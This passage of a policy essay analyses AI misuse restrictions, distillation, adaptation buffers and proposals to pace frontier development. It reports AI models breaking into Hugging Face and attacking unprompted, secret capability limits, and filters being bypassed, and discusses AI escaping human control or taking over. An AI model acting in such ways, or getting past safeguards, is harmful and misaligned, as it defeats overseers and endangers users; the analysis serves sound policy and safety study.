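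Anthropic's most recent restriction is a pause on releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described the pause on 30 November, along with other voluntary steps (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The pause was still in place in early December. It does not withdraw existing models, and vetted organisations can still use Mythos 5.2.

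Amodei (2026) argues in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the danger of misuse depends mainly on how developers protect their models and how they check those protections. The condition for ending the pause follows from this view, so a better filter can end it even if the next model is more capable. Outsiders could judge the decision to end the pause much more easily if Anthropic published the test the filters have to pass, including how many harmless requests they may block.

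### How access leaks through distillation

A competitor can copy some of a strong model's abilities without stealing anything from the company's computers. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model need not learn to refuse, because the competitor can leave refusals out of the training data.

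The cost of the answers is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. If the requests were split evenly across 1,000 accounts, each account would receive 1,000 answers, which could pass for ordinary business use.

Restricting a model's most dangerous answers only partly prevents developers from copying its abilities by training their own models on its output. They cannot directly collect exploits that the public version refuses to write. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and public models show those skills in ordinary answers. A developer who trains a model on those answers may get much of the hacking ability too.

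On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint in talks in July, defending distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

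Both statements can be true. A technique that companies routinely use on their own models may still break a rival's terms, and the fact that it is common doesn't make the copy any safer. It is harder to tell how much distillation contributes. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stricter account checks could keep capabilities restricted for considerably longer. Rivals would catch up anyway, only somewhat later, if distillation is just one factor. Neither claim is a measurement. As with filtered training data, the informative test would compare two models that differ only in the copied answers, and only the accused companies could easily run it.

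### Defenders and researchers left outside

Every restriction also shuts out people with good reasons to use a model. By June, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing therefore included at most about one in a thousand of them. Its members protect far more people than that share suggests, because they include the makers of software that much of the world runs. But their work does less for organisations that depend on other software, such as a hospital with an unusual old system, which gains little when Microsoft repairs Windows.

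Choosing who gets access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms. A small firm that applies for Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and have two certified testers. These requirements are sensible signs of honesty, but established firms will find them easier to meet. In the autumn, high demand pushed reviews past Anthropic's two-week target.

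The filters block some requests from defenders who rely on public models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon report blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Since other models could already do what the technique had unlocked, the filter probably added very little safety to offset the disruption to those users.

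Claude Opus 5 blocks a narrower range of requests. SecurityWeek reports that it is allowed to search source code for flaws, while its filters still block exploit writing and penetration testing. Anthropic expects the model to interrupt users about 85% less often than Fable 5. If restricted models are furthest ahead in exploit development, this approach gives defenders more help while withholding the capability that is hardest to find elsewhere.

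Restricting access by country can also exclude defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected that the June order kept foreign governments from using the models just when "allies are supposed to use it for cyber defence" (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it secretly limited how well the model could be used for AI research, and it withdrew the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Secret limits are a particular problem if access is the outcome being measured, because people who get a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has been restricted. Outside tests of the model may be wrong for the same reason.

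### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for limiting access. It treats AI as a dangerous material to keep away from terrorists, and argues that even rival states share an interest in this, as they do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers, protecting model weights from theft, and encouraging companies to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA manufacturers screen orders for known pathogens.

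Most terrorist groups and small criminal gangs cannot train a frontier model or break into a well-defended laboratory, so a barrier that would not stop a major state might still stop them. That protection fails if anyone who can get past the barrier then gives the model away.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such barriers will not last long. Nuclear controls depended on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known, and in their view adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. Maintaining the barriers would therefore require ever stricter measures, such as licences for new models and limits on open weights. They also warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could break a defence that relies on a single chokepoint.

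Under one definition, a government intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three, since it responded to a way around safeguards rather than to a known attack, burdened a company and its customers, and came from the executive without a new law. Glasswing fits the definition much less well, because Anthropic restricted its own product.

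Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience instead of restrictions. By resilience they mean society's ability to withstand attacks whatever tools the attackers use. For cybersecurity, this means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their security flaws. For biology, it means better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. As a precedent, they point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding these flaws and are free to download, and defenders have benefited greatly from them.

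The precedent is persuasive for finding flaws, but less so for exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports that a program has crashed, and a skilled person still has to turn the crash into an attack, but Mythos Preview developed many of its exploits without human guidance. The two authors also acknowledge that resilience needs funding, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American government's record on it as underwhelming.

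The two positions are closer than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that well-designed testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Both sides see value in screening DNA orders. They disagree mainly about how much governments should force companies to do once others have caught up. On either view, a temporary restriction is easy to justify if defenders use the head start it gives them, but a permanent one needs much stronger evidence that nobody else will release the same capability.

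### When an equivalent is free to download

A company might give only vetted defenders access to a model, and another developer might then publish the weights of one that is equally good at writing exploits. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are close to this case, although Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to the public.

Suppose 1,000 criminals want the capability, and the company's checks wrongly admit 1% of them, or 10 people. If 40% of the criminals have the skill and equipment to run the downloadable model, 400 can now use that instead. Assuming that those who fooled the checks are as likely as the rest to be able to run it, about 406 criminals have access in total, while the company's own indicator is still 1%.

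Suppose a rule makes the company cut its wrong approvals by 90%. Before the download appeared, this would have reduced the number of criminals with access from 10 to 1. Afterwards, it reduces the number from about 406 to about 401, a drop of only about 1%, even though the company's checks improve by the same amount. A regulator therefore needs to count everyone who can use the capability through any model, and judge the rule by the change in that total.

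The example assumes that the two models are equally capable. Two models can get the same score on an easy test while one is far better at difficult attacks. Testers should give both the same tools and number of attempts, and retrain the downloadable one as an attacker could. If the withheld model is still better at, say, attacking industrial control systems, restricting that ability remains worthwhile. Restricting abilities that the downloadable model matches mainly inconveniences defenders, since attackers would rather use a model that nobody monitors.

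In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark was December 2026. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, Anthropic's checks will still determine which defenders can use Mythos, but they will have little influence over which attackers have the same capabilities.

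## The time between a capability and protection against it

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Less than six months later, on 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers could now get similar help elsewhere. They found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could also build working exploits from start to finish without human help. It therefore makes sense to judge access restrictions by how much time they gain and how much defenders get done in that time.

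### Five dates and three intervals

For any dangerous capability, five dates are worth recording:

- A model first shows the capability in a developer's laboratory.
- The public can first use it, usually through a company's service.
- The developer's safeguards against its misuse start working.
- Someone releases an open-weight model with an equivalent capability, which people can run without safeguards.
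- Defenders outside the company finish their work, such as repairing software or setting up the screening of DNA orders.

Protection sometimes comes before a capability is widely available. A careful developer turns on its safeguards before the public gets access to a model, and defenders sometimes finish preparing before an open-weight model with the same capability appears.

The mitigation lag is the time from a capability's first appearance until a specified protection against its misuse is in place. Its length depends on the protection specified, since a company may have a filter running within weeks while hospitals take years to replace vulnerable machines. The adaptation buffer, Helen Toner's term, is the time from a capability's appearance at the frontier until it is widely available. The exposure window is the time when the capability is widely available but the defences against it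 are unfinished.

Take a capability that appears in month 0, becomes freely available in month 9 and meets finished defences in month 15. The mitigation lag is 15 months and the buffer is 9, which leaves an exposure window of 6 months. A rule can shrink the window from either end:

| | Freely available | Defences finished | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
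| Faster defence | Month 9 | Month 11 | 2 months |
| Slower spread | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Both | Month 12 | Month 11 | None |

A good rule therefore shortens the mitigation lag, lengthens the adaptation buffer, or both. These aims can conflict, because a restriction that keeps a model from attackers may also keep it from people who repair software. If the three-month delay in free availability also delayed the end of the repairs by two months, to month 17, the window would shrink only from 6 months to 5.

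The length of the window also doesn't show how many systems are open to attack. Suppose defenders have protected 60% of vulnerable systems by month 9 and protect the rest at a steady pace until month 15. During that six-month window, an average of 20% of systems are unprotected, which is as much exposure as leaving every system unprotected for 1.2 months. The danger may be greater than that average suggests, because attackers can search for unprotected systems. A regulator would want to know the share of systems protected at each date and which ones are protected last.

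### Why restriction only buys time

The idea of an adaptation buffer comes from Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Toner accepts their premises that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that society is not ready. But Toner rejects their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

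The argument depends on the difference between policies that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training frontier models costs more every year, so few developers can do it and a government can keep track of them. But once one developer has reached a fixed capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner estimates that a capability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Misuse by terrorists is a problem of fixed capabilities, because a model that can help someone make smallpox stays just as dangerous after better models appear.

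*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how training costs fall. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this pace, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. The paper also cites a count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

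Toner compares this to a world where bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a big plot of land.

Toner instead proposes treating the delay as preparation time and lengthening it where possible. One way is limited restriction, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is better forecasting, which lets defenders start before the capability arrives. In the example above, defenders who started and finished three months earlier would halve the exposure window, even if the capability spread just as fast.

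Toner warns that adaptation might fail if progress is very fast and several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. If a new dangerous capability appeared every four months and each took 15 months to defend against, defenders would be working on nearly four at once. Toner also warns that the buffer might be too short, or the work too hard, for even a single threat. For example, someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

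Toner also confines the argument to misuse, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that kind of problem. Export controls on advanced chips cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could still limit how many developers reach the frontier.

### How long the buffer is now

The delay between frontier models and their open-weight equivalents gives a rough measure of the buffer. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

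| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The buffer for this level of general ability lasted 64 days, from when Claude Fable 5.1 first reached it until those weights came out. The buffer for the higher level of Claude Fable 5.2 had not yet ended.

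Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can train for a public test, intentionally or not, so scores on it may overstate a model's ability.

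For misuse, the delay in the specific capability matters more than the delay in general ability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. As with Kimi, the six to seven months also include the weeks since the model's release. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates GLM-5.3's release to August, so its delay at release was probably closer to five months.

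Whether Mythos Preview's buffer has ended depends on how the capability is defined. GLM-5.3 ended it in August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, if the capability is building complete exploits without human help. But Epoch AI's scores suggest that, by late October, no open-weight model had matched everything Mythos Preview can do.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released after that comparison. Its delay in hacking capability may well be longer than 64 days, because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. A safeguard that still works after the weights are released can lengthen the delay for one dangerous capability while the model catches up in everything else.

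All these delays are measured from the public release of a proprietary model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The delays would be longer if measured from that earlier point, but outside defenders can use the extra time only if someone tells them what is coming.

The buffer also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang may have to wait for an open-weight model, while a state can build its own. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that according to most assessments, China either already has comparable cyber models or will have them in slightly under a year.

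### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues look for useful defences by dividing the path from AI to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety rules act on the first two stages. Adaptation means taking the capability and its spread as given and trying to reduce the resulting damage.

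Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and so gain access to secret files. Measures to *avoid* the harmful use make it harder or less worthwhile to attempt. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details private, and the state can make punishment likely. Measures to *defend* reduce the chance that the emails work once the criminal has sent them. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages and require a second employee's approval to open the most sensitive files. Measures to *remedy* limit the harm once the criminal gets in. For instance, the company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the criminal sells.

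For an attack on a power grid, the equivalent measures include better detection of intruders, networks through which operators share warnings, and spare equipment with plans for rapid repair. Partial measures at each stage can together reduce harm more than any one of them alone. If avoidance cuts the number of attempts by 20%, defence halves the success rate, and remedies reduce the damage per successful attack by 30%, expected harm falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of its original level. Defence alone, the most effective of the three, would reduce it to 50%.

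Adaptation also has the advantage of not restricting legitimate use. Removing virology from a model hinders students and doctors as well as terrorists, while stockpiling masks doesn't hinder legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues still regard adaptation as an addition to safeguards and access controls, and they make no claim about how well any particular measure would work. A government that wanted to judge its rules by dates would also have to estimate how long each measure takes.

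The framework defines resilience as society's capacity to adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later essay on it, describes a repeating cycle in which organisations identify and assess a risk, work out a response, and carry it out on a large enough scale. A country that completes this cycle faster shortens the mitigation lag for every later capability, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

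### Safeguards for biology in 2025

A developer can put its own safeguards in place quickly because it alone controls them. In early 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Toner quotes this warning and concludes that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun.

OpenAI released o3, the model that unexpectedly matched top virologists on a written test, on 16 April 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with protections called ASL-3, which combined tighter security for the model's weights with filters to block help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI first applied the safeguards for its High level in biology to ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and then to GPT-5 on 7 August.

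Anthropic's mitigation lag for Claude Opus 4 was zero days, counted from public release. OpenAI's was 92 days if counted from the release of o3. That model already had some biology protections at release, so the 92 days measure the wait for stronger ones. Neither figure includes the time the models spent in the laboratory before release.

The safeguards did not limit what people could do with other models. On 25 July, 64 days after the release of Claude Opus 4, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability (145.8 against 143.4). The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure help with biology, so the scores don't prove that someone blocked by Anthropic's filters could get the same help from Qwen. But the short gap between the releases suggests that a safeguard on a single model could be useful only briefly.

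A company can add a filter between one model and the next, but outside defences against biological weapons take years and require many organisations to cooperate. Toner's examples include a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring.

### Software repairs in 2026

The mitigation lag for hacking varies even more with the type of protection. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the day it announced the model, 7 April 2026. It released Fable 5, its first public model of this strength with filters against misuse, 63 days later, on 9 June. In early December, the world's vulnerable software was still not fully repaired. If the relevant capability is building exploits without human help, the exposure window opened with GLM-5.3 in August and had lasted more than three months by then.

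Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June. Someone then has to confirm each flaw and write, test and publish a fix, and users remain exposed until they install it.

Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before the finished update reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaws. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes to see whether it could work backwards to the flaws. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The cost was roughly $1,000 per release, which few criminals would find an obstacle. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Firefox's users at more than 200 million. Lee's experiment was a controlled test, and nobody attacked real users.

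Attackers can therefore learn from the fix itself where to look, and they now act on such information faster. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian security specialists, says that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and in some cases to hours.

Finding software flaws faster can increase exposure if fixes don't reach users faster too. When software makers publish 100 fixes a week and each takes two weeks to reach users, about 200 flaws are public and still open at any time. If AI helps them publish 300 fixes a week and delivery still takes two weeks, the number rises to 600. Each fix would have to reach users in under five days to bring it back to 200. The extra fixes are still worthwhile, since attackers with their own models might have found the same flaws. But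 a rule that rewarded companies for the number of flaws they found would overlook delivery, which now needs the most attention.

### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window". Its president, Greg Brockman, used the phrase in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and argued in *The Defender's Window* that companies had to automate much of their security within months because open-weight models were only a few months behind in hacking. He had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a simple personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, though he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own.

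In October OpenAI defined the window as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections "before advanced cyber offensive capabilities become widely available". This is the same period as the adaptation buffer, but OpenAI also claims that defenders have the advantage while it lasts.

OpenAI wants governments to use this time to set security requirements and pay for better defences. Under its blueprint, frontier model developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build products on them, and users would each have to secure the systems they control. The company also asks governments to help defenders get advanced AI, strengthen public institutions, and deal with decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

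OpenAI sells security tools and would gain from some of this spending, but the argument does not depend on its word. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls restricted access a kind of quarantine and warns that a head start means nothing if defenders waste it. It recommends deciding which defenders need help first, turning the models into tools they can use, and distributing those tools widely.

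The claim that the window is still open is true only for some capabilities. GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months when OpenAI published its blueprint, so defenders had no time left to prepare for the attacks that model can carry out. They still had time to prepare for stronger abilities, such as those of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index. OpenAI's tone has become more urgent, and *The defender's window is closing* acknowledges that agents can now run long cyber operations by abusing open-weight models. Governments would find it easier to act on a list of capabilities, each with the date by which defenders expect to need protection, than on a single window for all hacking.

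### Where the dates can mislead

The mitigation lag depends on when someone notices a capability, which gives companies a reason not to look for it. A company that first tests for a capability after its safeguards are ready can report a lag of zero. Honest companies also get the date wrong, as OpenAI did before the July break-in. Scores can also change between tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success in hacking competitions rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with another of its models in November, so a company that tested twice a year could easily have noticed the change months late.

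Evaluators can partly correct for this by running new tests on older models and moving the start date back if one passes. Companies can also act before they have a test result, as OpenAI did when it began planning as though each new model could reach its High level in hacking. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the hacking abilities of the latest models should not have surprised anyone who had followed the trend. On that view, a regulator could count the time from when a capability becomes foreseeable, which would make late discovery a weaker excuse.

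The exposure window is less vulnerable to this problem. If the capability in the example actually appeared three months before anyone noticed it, the true mitigation lag would be 18 months and the true buffer 12, but the window would still be 6 months. The window depends only on when the capability became freely available and when the defences were finished. Someone still has to test open-weight models promptly to find out when the capability became freely available.

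A safeguard can also be in place without working. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so an independent repeat would be useful. Amazon's researchers showed that Anthropic's own filters had also failed, on Fable 5. Protection for that model dates from its release on 9 June if having safeguards is enough, but from weeks later if they also had to stop Amazon's technique. A rule that measures the delay before protection should therefore specify what test a safeguard has to pass, and start counting again if the safeguard later fails.

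Some defences have no finishing date. Programmers write new flaws every day, and each stronger model may find old ones that its predecessors missed. For hacking, a standard for continuous work would be more sensible, such as repairing 95% of critical systems within a week of a fix becoming available. AI might eventually finish part of the job by removing whole classes of flaw from new programs, though not from the old ones that hospitals and power companies still run. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and Brockman expects mathematical proofs to establish the security of software that people could never have verified by hand.

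Biology may be a harder case because, although vaccines and screening reduce the danger from known pathogens, nobody can say when the world will be ready for one that does not exist yet. If a capability has no foreseeable defence, delaying its spread by three months still spares people three months of exposure, but they are then exposed indefinitely.

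## Rules that aim to slow capability itself

Since mid-2026, many people who build AI models have asked for rules that slow the growth of capability itself. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows, capability scores are a fair test of a pacing rule.

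### Why some developers want to slow down

The letter came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster progress. He said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

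*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

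Both reasons mainly concern AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, rather than people who misuse them. Filters that stop a criminal from getting help with an attack do little against a system that attacks without being asked. People who want pacing are therefore partly trying to prevent a different harm, and a rule that adequately limits misuse could still be too weak to prevent it.

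A separate argument for pacing does cover misuse. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes the underlying worry that AI develops faster than society can deal with it. Defenders may still be struggling with the effects of Mythos when an open equivalent comes out, and a legislature may take longer to pass a bill than developers take to produce a new generation of models.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

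### A limit on level and a limit on rate

A limit on level sets a capability that no model may exceed. *AI breakout time*, an essay written before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, bases such a limit on the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, governments could freeze each company at its present level, or let the others catch up with the leader but go no further.

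A limit on the rate of progress sets how much capability may grow in a given time. Suppose the best model scores 160 on some index and scores rise by 16 points a year. A limit of 168 on the score itself would change nothing for six months and then stop progress. A limit of 8 points a year would slow progress from the first day, but models would still reach 168 after a year and 176 after two.

Rules that limit how fast AI capability grows only postpone a dangerous capability. Capping the level of capability can prevent it for as long as the cap lasts, but someone has to decide in advance which level is too dangerous, and later whether to raise the cap.

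Governments could also limit which models companies use for their own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag from a freeze. Under a nine-month lag, a company could use March's models for research in December and April's in January, so the limit keeps moving. Under a freeze, no company could ever use a model above a fixed capability level to do AI research.

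### Four ways to pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of options a week after the open letter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the US government begin with the simplest:

- A temporary pause would stop companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring them to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers.
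- Required shares of computing power would allow some research. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.
- A cap on the models used to automate AI research would slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The suggested version is a lag of perhaps nine months.
- A maximum risk level would apply to each company, with outside assessors estimating the risk. The example given is less than 1% existential risk per month.

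They would impose either the required shares or the cap on research models, but not both. They would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so that auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company has little reason to use that share for secret improvements if its competitors can read what it produces.

Lifland and colleagues call the first three options "imperfect proxies" for the real goal, which is lower risk. A company could obey a limit on computing power and still build something dangerous, while another might have to delay a safe model. Their fourth option targets the risk itself, much as residual risk does for misuse. The risk limit has to be chosen carefully, though, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

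One advantage of regulating computing power is that people can count it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a system of audited disclosures. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to agree on something more durable.

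Deciding which jobs count is difficult. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define, and an experiment meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. In a supplement to the proposal, they conclude that companies could cheat the basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the true figure for a company that reported 15% could be 21%.

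Developers can also get around a cap on computing power through discoveries that need little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that such caps would be enough on their own. But among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the computing power required doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed cap will rule out more of them over time.

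### The dispute over safety cases

Many people in the industry prefer to pace AI development by safety case. Before a company deploys a model, it has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If they are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns. This resembles the AI Futures Project's fourth option, which in August the group called its best guess at the ideal system, provided governments had time to prepare. In November, Westover (2026) recommended against this approach for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the group's blog.

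Westover argues that even with a perfect test for whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, it would be a mistake to pace AI development only by blocking the deployments that failed. A company could get close to building a model too dangerous to deploy, and a thief could then take the model or the methods behind it. Companies would also have a reason to avoid public releases and hacking tests, where bad behaviour would show, so outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

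A company may also stop too late. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Rival companies and governments also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, gives them better evidence that it is serious.

Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous development would continue with that approval.

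Forecasts of a large outbreak differ by as much as 200-fold, which supports the view that methods for estimating risk are immature. Researchers have even less experience to draw on when they estimate the chance that a model escapes human control.

The objection about deployment is easier to answer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's November proposal, which would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. The assessment would cover security, and the government could block training as well as release. Safety cases of that kind would deal with theft and internal use. Auditors could also deal with the cliff by stopping companies well short of its estimated edge, but they would need to know roughly where that edge is.

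Limits on computing power also require judgement. Westover suggests cutting the computing power used for AI research to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, but does not estimate how much either cut would reduce risk. A cap alone also doesn't reward companies for being careful, and it gives them a strong incentive to choose efficient methods over safer ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that a risk limit would give a company a reason to adopt safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient.

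Westover lists delay as a minor problem with safety cases, which might hold companies back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first, or make people wait longer for the benefits. Westover's own plan has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. A company that fails a safety case can resume by making its model safer, whereas a company under a cap has to wait until the government changes the cap.

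Westover's argument is persuasive against relying on safety cases alone, but much weaker against requiring them alongside a simpler limit. Westover agrees that risk assessment should help determine the pace.

### How to measure a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues suggest tracking capability with a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's index of general ability. A pacing rule succeeds if the index grows more slowly than it would have without the rule.

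Past growth may be a poor guide to how fast capability would have grown without a rule, which makes the rule's effect hard to measure. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 16 points a year, and AI's growing role in research would have raised this to 40, but a rule holds it to 25. Progress has sped up by more than half, even though the rule has prevented 15 points of growth a year. Conversely, a chip shortage could slow progress and make a useless rule look effective.

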